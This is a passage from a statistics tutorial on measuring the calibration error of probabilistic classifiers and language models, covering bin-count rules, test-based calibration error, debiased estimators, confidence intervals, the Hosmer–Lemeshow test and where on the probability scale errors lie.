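
√(ln(2B/δ)/(2(β − 1))) + 1/β

of the true frequency in its bin. The analyst then uses as many bins as this limit allows. For 10,000 predictions, a limit of 0.05 and 95 per cent confidence, the answer is eight bins of 1,250. The guarantee needs no normal approximation, but like the 0.5/√β ceiling it ignores how rare the event is, so it says little about bins near 0 and 1.

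Chatterjee and Barber tested 10, N^(1/3), √N and N/20 bins on simulated data with a known calibration curve, where N is the number of predictions. Using 10 bins missed much of the calibration error when the curve oscillated. Using N/20 bins always overestimated the error, because each bin holds only 20 predictions however large the sample is. With N^(1/3) or √N bins, the estimates approached the true error as N grew, but they needed more data when the curve was more complicated.

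They also tested four models that judge whether Amazon reviews are positive, using samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews. Ten bins worked well for two models, but both ten bins and the cube-root rule were noticeably inaccurate for the other two. Estimates using the square-root rule gradually approached the reference value as the samples grew. That value was also a binned estimate, made from 50,000 reviews and corrected for noise, so this comparison is less conclusive than the simulations.

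### Test-based calibration error

Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023), in *TCE*, use the labels to set the bin edges. They start from the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which goes through the predictions in order of score and merges neighboring bins whenever the observed frequency fails to rise from one to the next. Of all sets of bins with rising frequencies, the resulting set has frequencies with the lowest Brier score. Some of its bins can be tiny and others huge, so they require each bin to hold between 1/20 and 1/5 of the predictions, which gives between 5 and 20 bins. With these limits, the frequency can dip slightly from one bin to the next.

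The test-based calibration error (TCE) replaces the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies with a statistical test. For each prediction with score q, a binomial test checks whether the labels in its bin are compatible with a true probability of q. The TCE is the percentage of predictions that fail. If all the tested hypotheses were true, the TCE would roughly equal the test's significance level, for example 5 per cent.

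A comparison of TCE with ECE used a simple classifier trained on artificial data and tested on 6,000 cases. In some tests, the event was more or less common than in training.

| Event rate in training | Event rate in test | TCE | TCE with ten equal-mass bins | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 7.3% | 10.9% | 0.0138 |
| 50% | 40% | 96.1% | 96.5% | 0.0963 |
| 1% | 1% | 3.4% | 0.2% | 0.0017 |
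| 1% | 0% | 95.5% | 68.7% | 0.0094 |
| 1% | 2% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 0.0139 |

When the rare event became twice as common, the ECE was 0.0139, almost the same as for the well-calibrated model of the common event. The TCE differed clearly between the two cases.

The fourth row also shows an effect of bin size. Each of the ten equal-mass bins holds 600 predictions, and seeing no events in 600 cases rules out only rates above about 0.5 per cent. A bin of the maximum size, 1,200, can rule out rates above 0.25 per cent, which probably explains why more predictions failed with the other binning method.

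TCE measures the share of predictions that differ detectably from the observed frequency, not how far they differ, so with enough data even a trivial error will push TCE toward 100 per cent. It also compares every score in a bin with a single frequency, which penalizes wide bins. Suppose the 800 constructed predictions between 0.1 and 0.9 were perfectly calibrated and shared one bin. The bin's frequency would be about 0.5, and only scores between roughly 0.465 and 0.535 would pass at the 5 per cent level, so about nine in ten correct predictions would fail. TCE is therefore more useful near 0 and 1, where the bins are narrow, than in a sparse middle.

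### The rules applied to the constructed data

The next table shows each rule applied to the 10,000 constructed predictions. Every row except the last uses equal-mass bins. The assumptions about how scores and gaps are spread within the six groups are the same as before.

| Rule | Bins | Predictions per bin | Ceiling on SE | Widest bin | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 200 | 50 | 200 | 0.035 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
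| β = 5,000 | 2 | 5,000 | 0.007 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| Sturges | 15 | 667 | 0.019 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| Cube root, rounded down | 21 | 476 | 0.023 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Square root | 100 | 100 | 0.050 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Error of at most 0.05 in every bin | 8 | 1,250 | 0.014 | 0.6 | 0.07 |
| Size limits of N/20 and N/5 | 5–20 | 500–2,000 | 0.011–0.022 | at least 0.4 | at most 0.13 |

The ECE is between 0.013 and 0.016 for all the rules that give a definite number of bins, so you can't tell from it that most of them understate the largest gap. With two bins of 5,000 predictions, a gap of 0.15 appears as only 0.02. Nguyen and O'Connor chose that bin size for far larger test sets, and it is too large for this one.

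The largest gap also depends on where the bin edges fall. The cube root of 10,000 is 21.5, and rounding down to 21 bins gives a largest gap of 0.10, while rounding up to 22 gives 0.12. The Sturges rule uses fewer bins than either, but its largest gap is 0.11.

Only the two rules with the smallest bins recover the full gap of 0.15, but their estimates are noisier. In the middle of the scale, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 0.07 with 200 predictions per bin and 0.10 with 100.

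### A procedure

The following procedure starts with how large an error must be to change a decision, which none of the standard formulas for the number of bins takes into account.

1. Decide on the smallest gap that matters, g, separately for the middle and the ends of the scale if necessary.
2. Compute the bin size at which two standard errors equal g: β = 4p(1 − p)/g².
3. Build the bins and check how wide they are.
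4. Repeat with half and double the bin size.
5. Report all three results, with the bin sizes and widths.

For a gap of 0.05 in the middle of the scale, p = 0.5 gives β = 400. Near the ends, p should be the rate we want to detect. To detect that an event predicted at 0.5 per cent happens 1 per cent of the time, we set g = 0.005 and p = 0.01, which gives β of about 1,600. If the predicted rate is 1 in 1,000 and the true rate is 2 in 1,000, β is about 8,000. With these values of β, when the true gap is exactly g, the observed gap will exceed the two-standard-error margin only about half the time. Doubling β raises this to about 80 per cent.

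In the constructed data, 400 predictions in the middle cover 0.4 of the scale, which is too wide to describe what happens at a score of 0.7. Getting 400 predictions in every tenth of the scale between 0.1 and 0.9 would take a random sample four times as large, or 30,000 more labels. But the scores are known before anyone labels the cases, so the analyst can pick extra cases from the middle and needs only 2,400 more labels. Choosing cases by score alone does not distort local precision, but the ECE must still weight each bin by its share of the original predictions.

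Without extra labels, the results for a target of 400 are as follows.

| β | Bins | Widest bin | Ceiling on SE | Largest gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 0.2 | 0.035 | 0.15 | 0.016 |
| 400 | 25 | 0.4 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.016 |
| 800 | 12 | 0.6 | 0.018 | 0.10 | 0.015 |

Halving the bin size raises the largest gap from 0.10 to 0.15. A change of that size in a single bin could easily be noise, but the two neighboring bins between 0.5 and 0.9 both have a gap of 0.15, and together they hold 400 predictions with a margin of about 0.05. The larger bins were therefore probably diluting a real error. If the gaps in the smaller bins had instead scattered above and below the earlier result, the extra detail would most likely be noise. Reporting only β = 800 would give the smoothest of the three curves but hide the model's overestimate of 0.15 between 0.5 and 0.9.

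## Telling real miscalibration from sampling noise

Even a perfectly calibrated model has gaps, because the number of true cases in a bin varies from sample to sample. Before acting on a gap or an ECE, we need to know how large it could be by chance.

### Why a perfectly calibrated model has a positive ECE

Suppose a calibrated model gives each of 100 cases a score of 0.7. One sample might contain 66 true cases and another 74, so the gap between the score and the observed frequency is 0.04 in the first and −0.04 in the second. Over many samples, these gaps average out to zero. But the ECE uses absolute values, so both samples count as 0.04 and the chance errors don't cancel.

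The gap of a calibrated model is roughly normally distributed around zero, and its standard deviation is the bin's standard error, σ = √(p(1 − p)/β). The average absolute gap is therefore

2 ∫₀^∞ x · e^(−x²/(2σ²)) / (σ√(2π)) dx = σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ

For the 100 predictions at 0.7, σ is 0.046 and the average absolute gap is 0.037.

If N predictions are split equally among B bins, the observed frequency in a bin with true probability p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)B/N). The ECE of a calibrated model therefore grows with the square root of the number of bins, and quadrupling the bins doubles it.

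Noise inflates the measured gap most for the best-calibrated models, because their true gaps are smallest. If the true gap is zero, the average measured gap is 0.8σ. If the true gap is σ, the average is 1.17σ, and if it is 2σ, the average is 2.02σ. Noise seldom changes the sign of a large gap, so its upward and downward errors nearly cancel.

The next table shows the results when each of the six groups in the constructed data is split into 1, 4 or 25 equal bins. The calculation assumes that the observed frequencies are the true ones and that every prediction equals its group's mean score.

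| Bins | Average ECE of a calibrated model with the same scores | Average ECE of the constructed model |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.003 | 0.016 |
| 24 | 0.006 | 0.017 |
| 150 | 0.016 | 0.023 |

A perfectly calibrated model would have the same ECE with 150 bins as the constructed model has with six. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the number of predictions and the number of bins.

### Why the ECE can also be too low

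With unlimited data there is no sampling noise, and any bias from binning is downward. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that the binned error then never exceeds the true calibration error, because the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values.

Kumar and colleagues also looked for hidden error in a real image classifier. They recalibrated it on 20,000 ImageNet images, used another 5,000 to set equal-mass bins and measured the error on a further 25,000. The RMS error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. Such a rise is evidence of hidden error only if sampling noise can't explain it. With 100 bins and 25,000 images, noise alone could give a calibrated model an RMS error of up to 0.03 unless the analyst subtracts it.

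Chatterjee and Barber show that the bias from noise becomes negligible in large samples if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of predictions.

### Simulations with a known true error

Real data never show the true calibration error, so they can't show which bias is larger in practice. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, used simulations instead. They started from the published outputs of ten image classifiers, which covered four network designs and three sets of pictures (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet). For each classifier, they took these steps:

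1. Fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve on the scale from 0 to 1, to the model's confidence in its top answers.
2. Fit a smooth calibration curve to the relation between confidence and accuracy.
3. Calculate the true RMS calibration error from the two fitted curves.
4. Draw 1,000 artificial data sets of a given size from the curves and measure the calibration error in each.

An estimator's bias is its average over the 1,000 data sets minus the true error. The fitted scores were tightly clustered for some models, including a CIFAR-10 network with an average confidence of 0.98.

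Roelofs and colleagues compared seven estimators. Six were binned: the ordinary binned error, a debiased version and a new "sweep" version, each computed with both fixed-width and equal-mass bins. The seventh smoothed the data instead. The ordinary and debiased versions used 15 bins.

Equal-mass bins consistently gave less bias than fixed-width bins. Roelofs and colleagues explain that most predictions land in the top fixed-width bin, while the lower bins hold too few for a good estimate. The advantage was smaller on ImageNet, where the confidences were less crowded. Posocco and Bonnefoy got a result less favorable to equal-mass bins for top answers, but the findings are compatible because they judged estimators by total error, which includes variance as well as bias.

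Estimates of calibration error were most biased for well-calibrated models. Even with 5,000 predictions, the ordinary estimate from fixed-width bins could be 2 percentage points too high for a perfectly calibrated model. With 200 predictions, an estimate of 12 per cent could mean a true error of 5 or 8 per cent, depending on how the scores were distributed.

#### The sweep rule

In sweep binning, the analyst starts with two equal-mass bins and increases the number by one at a time. When the observed frequency first falls from one bin to the next, the analyst stops and uses the previous number. A sensible model should not become less accurate as its confidence rises, so a fall is probably noise from bins that have become too small.

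With equal-mass bins, the sweep estimate had an average absolute bias of 0.35, presumably in percentage points, compared with 0.50 for the debiased estimate. But the debiased estimate had the lower bias for perfectly calibrated models. When Roelofs and colleagues simulated a calibrated model with evenly spread scores, four or fewer bins worked best, but the sweep rule used too many.

The rule can also give too few bins when many scores lie near 0. Suppose that 1 per cent of the 6,000 lowest constructed predictions come true, whatever their score. With four equal-mass bins, the lowest two fall entirely within this group, so their frequencies are in the wrong order about half the time. The rule would usually stop at three or four bins. With four, the RMS error would be 0.018 instead of the 0.035 found with the six original groups.

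#### Choosing a recalibration method

Roelofs and colleagues also tested whether a better estimator leads to better decisions. For each of the ten classifiers, they used calibration error to choose among three recalibration methods: histogram binning, temperature scaling and isotonic regression. Using the sweep estimate led to the right choice for seven classifiers. Using the ordinary ECE led to the right choice for three, no better than the average of 3.3 expected from choosing at random.

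However, ten classifiers are a small sample. The sweep estimate was right wherever the ordinary one was, and on four more classifiers. If the two estimators were equally good, all four differences would still favor the sweep estimate one time in 16. The "right" method was also estimated, from fitted curves.

#### How much data it takes to detect an error

In another simulation, Roelofs and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent and measured how often each estimator missed a real error. Detecting an error of 2 per cent took more than 10,000 predictions. With fewer than 500 predictions, the estimators reliably detected only errors above 10 per cent. The sweep estimate missed fewer errors than the ordinary one, particularly below 10,000 predictions.

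These limits apply to evenly spread scores. If the model is calibrated, p(1 − p) averages 0.17 for those scores but would average 0.03 for the constructed scores. With the same number of equal-mass bins, the noise in the RMS error would be about 0.4 times as large for the constructed scores, so smaller errors would be detectable.

#### Limits and later work

The simulations covered only the top answers of image classifiers. They may have favored the sweep rule, which assumes that calibration curves rise with confidence, because all the fitted curves do. The fits were also imperfect. The ordinary ECE differed between real and simulated data by 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points, a sizable difference for the CIFAR-10 models, whose ECEs were between 6 and 7 per cent.

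In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) applied the sweep rule to 30 language models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and found that training models to follow instructions made their calibration significantly worse. The image-classifier simulations can't show how accurate the rule is for language models.

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer benchmark with known true errors. The paper's own estimator, which needs no bins, was among the most accurate of the 17 tested on this benchmark for yes/no events.

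### Subtracting the noise

The squared error allows a simple correction. If a bin's score is q and its true frequency is p, the average squared gap is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)/β

Noise adds p(1 − p)/β whatever the true gap is, so we can estimate this amount and subtract it. Using the observed frequency f, the estimate is f(1 − f)/(β − 1). The denominator is β − 1 because f(1 − f) is on average slightly smaller than p(1 − p), by a factor of (β − 1)/β. With the same symbols as in the RMS formula, the debiased squared error is

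Σᵢ (nᵢ/N) · [ (sᵢ − fᵢ)² − fᵢ(1 − fᵢ)/(nᵢ − 1) ]

Kumar and colleagues took this estimator from meteorology, where two papers had proposed it in 2012.

For the six constructed groups, subtracting the correction of 0.000060 from the uncorrected squared error of 0.001204 lowers the RMS error from 0.0347 to 0.0338. Nearly three quarters of the correction comes from the two groups between 0.1 and 0.9, which contain few predictions and have observed frequencies far from 0 and 1.

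The correction matters much more with many small bins. With the 150 bins from the earlier table, the uncorrected RMS error would average about 0.052, while the debiased estimate would stay near 0.035.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the debiased estimator also needs less data. To measure the squared error to within half its value, the number of predictions required is roughly proportional to B, the number of bins, for the ordinary estimator and to √B for the debiased one. In their tests on samples from 7,000 CIFAR-10 images, the debiased estimates were closer to the value for the full set, especially with small samples or many bins.

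Debiasing can't recover errors that cancel within a bin. It also fails for a bin with only one prediction, because it divides by β − 1, which is then zero. *h-calibration* therefore uses it with equal-mass bins but not with fixed-width ones. The debiased estimate is negative when the gaps are smaller than chance would usually make them, and the data then contain no detectable error.

The ECE has no exact correction of this kind. Berta and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimator is impossible even in the simplest case. For example, when β predictions have the same score q, the average of any estimate based on their labels is a polynomial in the true frequency p. The squared error (q − p)² is also a polynomial in p, but |q − p| is not, because it has a corner at p = q.

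The ECE that a calibrated model would have by chance is useful for comparison, but we should not subtract it from a model's ECE. For the six constructed groups, the chance value is 0.003, so subtracting it would reduce the ECE from 0.016 to 0.013. That correction is too large, because noise adds only about 0.0001 to the constructed model's ECE. Noise adds so little because most of the model's gaps are large compared with their standard errors.

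### Which gaps are real

A confidence interval for each bin's true frequency shows which gaps chance could explain. Near 0 and 1, where the usual interval of f ± 1.96 standard errors works badly, the Wilson interval is better. It includes every frequency p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of f when we calculate the standard error from p instead of f. With z = 1.96, its limits are

[ f + z²/(2β) ± z√( f(1 − f)/β + z²/(4β²) ) ] / (1 + z²/β)

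If no events occur in a bin, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to about 3.8/β.

The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval instead uses the binomial distribution directly. It contains the true frequency at least 95 per cent of the time but is often wider than necessary. Wilson intervals contain the true frequency closer to 95 per cent of the time on average, but can do so less often for some frequencies.

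| Score range | Mean score | Observed frequency | 95% Wilson interval | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.02 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.008–0.013 | −3.9 |
| 0.02–0.1 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.047–0.076 | −1.3 |
| 0.1–0.5 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.210–0.295 | 2.3 |
| 0.5–0.9 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.501–0.598 | 6.0 |
| 0.9–0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.876–0.920 | 4.4 |
| 0.98–1 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.984–0.994 | 1.9 |

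The last column divides each gap by the standard error calculated from the observed frequency. The gap between 0.5 and 0.9 is six standard errors, far too large to be due to chance.

The top group is a closer call. Its gap is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual 1.96, but the mean score of 0.995 lies outside the Wilson interval. The three methods give these ranges for the share of false cases:

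| Method | 95% interval for the share of false cases |
|---|---|
| Usual | 0.50–1.50% |
| Exact | 0.56–1.64% |
| Wilson | 0.61–1.64% |

Only the usual interval includes the predicted share of 0.5 per cent, and it barely does. If the scores were right, 15 or more false cases would occur about 1 per cent of the time, so this result is fairly strong evidence of a real error.

Checking six groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. Even for a calibrated model, there is a 26 per cent chance that at least one of six 95 per cent intervals misses the mean score. A simple remedy is to divide the 5 per cent by six and count a group's gap as miscalibration only if its p-value is below 0.8 per cent. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the model is calibrated. It is about 2 per cent in the top group and 3 per cent for scores between 0.1 and 0.5, so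 neither gap meets this stricter threshold. The gaps for scores below 0.02, between 0.5 and 0.9, and between 0.9 and 0.98 all do.

### Resampling the labels

To test the whole model at once, we can simulate what would happen if its scores were correct:

1. For each prediction, draw a new label that is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise.
2. Calculate the ECE or RMS error with the same bins.
3. Repeat this 999 times.
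4. Count how many simulated errors are at least as large as the real one, add 1 and divide by 1,000.

The result is the p-value for the model as a whole. For the six constructed groups, the simulated ECEs would average 0.003, and about 95 per cent would be below 0.005. The real ECE, 0.016, is far above that range.

This test works with any bins, including very small ones and bins for tied scores, because it doesn't assume a normal distribution. If the bins depend on the labels, as in the sweep rule, each simulation has to recompute them. The test assumes that the labels are independent, and dependence can make chance errors look real. A small p-value shows that the model is not perfectly calibrated, but not how large the error is.

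### A confidence interval for the total error

Nguyen and O'Connor simulate an interval for the RMS error. For each bin, they draw a new frequency from a normal distribution centered on the observed frequency f, with variance f(1 − f)/β, and set any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. They calculate the RMS error from these new frequencies, repeat the process 10,000 times, and take the mean of the results plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. For the six constructed groups, the interval is about 0.026 to 0.044.

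The method fails when a bin has no events, because f(1 − f) is then zero and every simulation gives the same frequency. One solution is to draw the frequency from a beta distribution with parameters k + ½ and β − k + ½, where k is the number of events. This distribution still has some spread when k is zero.

The simulation also adds noise to frequencies that are already noisy. For a calibrated model, this doubles the average squared gap, so the interval is centered about 40 per cent too high. The ordinary bootstrap, which draws predictions from the test set with replacement, has the same problem.

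Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, designed an interval that avoids it. For a yes/no event, their estimate of the squared error is

T = (1/N) Σᵢ [1/(nᵢ − 1)] Σ (yₐ − qₐ)(y_b − q_b)

where the inner sum covers all ordered pairs of different predictions a and b in bin i. If the model is calibrated, the products are positive and negative in balance and average zero. Leaving out the products of a prediction with itself, which are never negative, removes the bias from noise.

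The difficulty is that, with a fixed number of bins, the random variation in T shrinks in proportion to 1/N if the model is calibrated, but only in proportion to 1/√N if it is not. Sun and colleagues' interval allows for both cases. It never extends below zero, and it includes zero if T is small enough for a calibrated model to have produced it. Taking square roots of the limits gives an interval for the RMS error.

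Their formula gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.024 to 0.042 for the RMS error across the six constructed groups. This interval is approximate because the theory assumes many bins of equal width.

Sun and colleagues tested 90 per cent intervals on simulated sets of 100 predictions. For models with small calibration errors, the bootstrap intervals contained the true error much less than 90 per cent of the time, while the intervals from their own method reached 90 per cent. When they varied the number of bins, their method fell below 90 per cent in only one setting, which combined crowded scores with 10 fixed-width bins.

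The choice of interval can change the conclusion. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the estimated RMS error was 4.5 per cent. The bootstrap interval ran from 3.0 to 11.3 per cent, which suggests that the model is miscalibrated. The new interval ran from 0 to 8.3 per cent, so the model may be perfectly calibrated or substantially miscalibrated.

Small tests of language models give equally uncertain results. Sun and colleagues asked four models 100 multiple-choice questions about business ethics and calculated the ECE of their stated confidences with 20 bins.

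| Model | ECE | Significantly miscalibrated? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 37.3% | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 13.9% | No |
| Qwen-3-8B | 9.0% | No |
| Qwen-3-14B | 7.2% | No |

Chance alone can easily produce calibration errors of 7 or 9 per cent. Suppose a calibrated model gets 80 per cent of 100 answers right and its confidences fall evenly into five bins. Each bin has 20 answers, so its accuracy has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and the ECE would average about 7 per cent.

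With 10,000 test images, the intervals are narrow enough to compare methods. On CIFAR-100, a network recalibrated with temperature scaling had an RMS error of 5.2 per cent, with an interval from 4.3 to 6.0. The same network design trained with focal loss, which is meant to reduce overconfidence, had an error of 7.7 per cent, with an interval from 6.8 to 8.4.

None of these intervals is valid if the model was trained on the test cases. When Sun and colleagues evaluated a network only on pictures from its training set, they measured a calibration error very close to zero.

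### The Hosmer–Lemeshow test

Medical researchers have long used a test that David Hosmer and Stanley Lemeshow published in 1980 for logistic regression, a standard model for yes/no outcomes. The usual version sorts patients by predicted risk and divides them into ten groups of equal size, which are equal-mass bins. In each group, it compares the observed number of events, O, with the expected number, E, which is the sum of the predicted risks. The statistic is

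H = Σᵢ [ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)²/Eᵢ + (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)²/(nᵢ − Eᵢ) ]

which equals

H = Σᵢ nᵢ(sᵢ − fᵢ)² / (sᵢ(1 − sᵢ))

Each term is therefore the square of the gap measured in standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the mean score. Sun and colleagues point out that if you replace the denominators Eᵢ and nᵢ − Eᵢ with the group size nᵢ and divide by N, H becomes an ordinary binned estimate of the squared error.

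If the model is calibrated, H approximately follows a chi-square distribution. Its degrees of freedom equal the number of groups minus two when the test is run on the data used to fit the logistic regression, and the number of groups when it is run on new data.

For the six constructed groups, H is 124. If the data were not used to fit the model, the test has six degrees of freedom and a 5 per cent cut-off of 12.6, so it clearly rejects perfect calibration. The 6,000 predictions below 0.02 contribute 24 per cent of H but only 1 per cent of the squared calibration error, so H is far more sensitive than the squared error to miscalibration near 0 and 1. However, the chi-square approximation becomes unreliable when a group has fewer than about five expected events or non-events, which is common at the ends of the scale.

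The result can depend on the grouping. Suppose the same frequencies came from only 1,000 predictions. H would be 12.4, just below the cut-off, with a p-value of 0.053. If we merged the groups from 0.02 to 0.1 and from 0.1 to 0.5, their opposite errors would partly cancel and H would fall to 11.8. But with five groups the cut-off is 11.1, so the test would now reject calibration, with a p-value of 0.038. (Some expected counts would be too small for a real test, but the arithmetic shows how easily a borderline result can change.)

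H also grows in proportion to the number of predictions if the frequencies stay the same. In a small study, the test can easily miss a serious error, so a high p-value is not evidence of good calibration. In a very large study, it rejects models whose errors are too small to matter. If every gap in the constructed data were a tenth as large, the largest would be 0.015 instead of 0.15, and the ECE would be 0.0016. H would be 1.2 with 10,000 predictions, far below the cut-off, but 124 with a million, which gives the same p-value as for the original model. With that much data, an analyst should compare the confidence interval for each gap with the smallest gap that would change a decision.

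## Finding where on the scale the error lies

An ECE of 0.016 could come from slight errors everywhere or from serious errors in a few predictions. To find out which, we can split the total into one contribution per bin.

### Each bin's contribution

A bin contributes its share of the predictions times the size of its gap, (nᵢ/N) · |sᵢ − fᵢ|, to the ECE. Its contribution to the squared error is (nᵢ/N) · (sᵢ − fᵢ)². Dividing each contribution by the total gives these percentages for the constructed data:

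| Score range | Share of predictions | Gap | Share of ECE | Share of squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.02 | 60% | −0.005 | 18% | 1% |
| 0.02–0.1 | 10% | −0.01 | 6% | 1% |
| 0.1–0.5 | 4% | +0.05 | 12% | 8% |
| 0.5–0.9 | 4% | +0.15 | 37% | 75% |
| 0.9–0.98 | 7% | +0.05 | 22% | 15% |
| 0.98–1 | 15% | +0.005 | 5% | 0.3% |

The 400 predictions between 0.5 and 0.9 are the largest source of error by both measures, but the 6,000 lowest predictions account for a much smaller share of the squared error than of the ECE. Multiplying a bin's ECE contribution by N gives the difference between the expected and actual numbers of true cases, which is 60 in the group from 0.5 to 0.9 and 30 in the lowest group. The squared error multiplies each difference by the gap again, so each case of difference counts 30 times as much in the group from 0.5 to 0.9, where the gap is 0.15, as in the lowest group,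 where it is 0.005.

The maximum calibration error (MCE) is simply the largest gap in any bin:

MCE = maxᵢ |sᵢ − fᵢ|

The MCE is 0.15 for the six constructed groups. It ignores how many predictions a bin holds, so the bin that sets the MCE can differ from the one that contributes most to the ECE.

This happens in a forecasting test in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025). Nel gave five language models 300 questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade on future events, and asked for the probability that the answer to each would be "yes". All the questions closed after the models' training data ended. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.5, with shares calculated from Nel's published bins.

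| Score range | Predictions | Mean score | Frequency of "yes" | Gap | Share of ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 36 | 0.054 | 0.194 | −0.14 | 14% |
| 0.1–0.2 | 32 | 0.151 | 0.188 | −0.04 | 3% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 42 | 0.248 | 0.333 | −0.09 | 10% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 31 | 0.359 | 0.355 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 36 | 0.439 | 0.333 | +0.11 | 11% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 34 | 0.566 | 0.353 | +0.21 | 20% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 29 | 0.641 | 0.724 | −0.08 | 7% |
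| 0.7–0.8 | 24 | 0.751 | 0.542 | +0.21 | 14% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 16 | 0.854 | 0.688 | +0.17 | 7% |
| 0.9–1 | 20 | 0.946 | 0.700 | +0.25 | 14% |

The top bin has the largest gap, which is the MCE. The bin from 0.5 to 0.6 contributes most to the ECE and to the squared error, because its gap is nearly as large and it has 34 predictions, compared with 20 in the top bin.

The MCE is also the least stable of the three measures. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, the untuned model's ECE was 0.097 on 1,000 questions and 0.101 on 800 of them, while its MCE rose from 0.199 to 0.279. The MCE is biased upward too, because it takes the largest of several noisy gaps. In the constructed data, the four fixed-width bins between 0.5 and 0.9 all have a true gap of 0.15, but with about 100 predictions in each, the largest measured gap would average about 0.20.

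### Absolute, relative and log-odds gaps

These measures all use absolute gaps, which are small near 0 and 1 even when the scores are wrong by a large factor. In the lowest constructed group, for example, the scores are half the real rate.

A relative gap compares the predicted and observed rates of the rarer outcome. Near 0 this is the event itself, and near 1 it is the failure of the event to happen. A log-odds gap treats both ends alike:

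log-odds gap = ln(s/(1 − s)) − ln(f/(1 − f))

Here s is the bin's average score and f is its observed frequency. A log-odds gap of 0.69 means the odds are wrong by a factor of two.

| Score range | Absolute gap | Rarer outcome, predicted | Rarer outcome, observed | Log-odds gap | Share of excess log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.02 | −0.005 | 0.5% | 1% | −0.70 | 22% |
| 0.02–0.1 | −0.01 | 5% | 6% | −0.19 | 2% |
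| 0.1–0.5 | +0.05 | 30% | 25% | +0.25 | 5% |
| 0.5–0.9 | +0.15 | 30% | 45% | +0.65 | 38% |
| 0.9–0.98 | +0.05 | 5% | 10% | +0.75 | 28% |
| 0.98–1 | +0.005 | 0.5% | 1% | +0.70 | 6% |

Four of the six groups now have errors of similar size, and the largest is between 0.9 and 0.98.

Log loss is the average of −ln of the probability given to what happened. Miscalibration adds f · ln(f/s) + (1 − f) · ln((1 − f)/(1 − s)) to a bin's log loss, and the last column shows this excess multiplied by the bin's share of predictions. The lowest group accounts for 22 per cent of the excess log loss but only 1 per cent of the squared error.

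Log-odds gaps are noisy near 0 and 1. The gap of 0.70 in the top group is based on 15 false cases and has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for the group from 0.5 to 0.9. A bin with no true cases, or no false ones, has no finite log-odds gap. Nguyen and O'Connor chose squared error over log loss for a similar reason. Log loss can grow without limit near 0, and they suspected this would be a problem when both the scores and the frequencies are estimates.

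#### Which gap matters for a decision

A wrong probability changes a yes/no decision only if the threshold for acting lies between the predicted and the true probability. Suppose a $1 inspection prevents a $150 loss. The inspection is worthwhile when the probability of the loss is above 1/150, or about 0.0067. The lowest constructed group has an average score of 0.005, so a user would skip the inspection. The true rate is 0.010, so inspecting all 6,000 cases would cost $6,000 and prevent 60 losses worth $9,000. The gap of 0.005 therefore costs the user $3,000. The gap of 0.15 in the middle group costs nothing in this example, because the inspection is worthwhile at both 0.70 and 0.55.

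If the precaution cost $90 instead, the threshold would be 0.6. The user would take the precaution for the 400 cases in the middle group, spending $36,000 to prevent 220 losses worth $33,000. The middle gap would cost $3,000, and the lowest group's gap would cost nothing.

In general, the threshold for acting, expressed as odds, is the net loss from acting on a false case divided by the net gain from acting on a true one. If the predicted odds are wrong by a factor of two, the decision is wrong whenever this ratio lies between the predicted and true odds, a range that spans a factor of two at any score. The log-odds gap is therefore the better guide when a small precaution can prevent a large loss, as in screening for a rare disease.

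Relative errors in probabilities near 1 also matter when many steps must all succeed. A task with 100 independent steps succeeds 61 per cent of the time if each step has a success probability of 0.995, but 37 per cent of the time if that probability is 0.99.

Absolute error matters when you add up probabilities, for instance to estimate how many orders will be fraudulent or how many staff to hire. The signed gaps show the error in the total. The constructed scores add up to 2,637.5 expected true cases, but the actual number is 2,555. The middle group's total is 60 too high, while the lowest group's is 30 too low, which offsets part of the excess.

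### Older language-processing models

Nguyen and O'Connor found that models can be miscalibrated in different parts of the scale even when they do the same task about equally well. Their two classifiers predicted whether a tweet had originally contained a smiley, and both gave scores that were too extreme at both ends of the scale. Naive Bayes, which treats each word as independent evidence and so counts related words more than once, had an RMS calibration error of 0.105. Logistic regression, which learns the weights of all the words together, had an error of 0.041. Naive Bayes was still slightly better at the task, with an F1 score (an average of precision and recall) of 73.8 per cent against 72.9.

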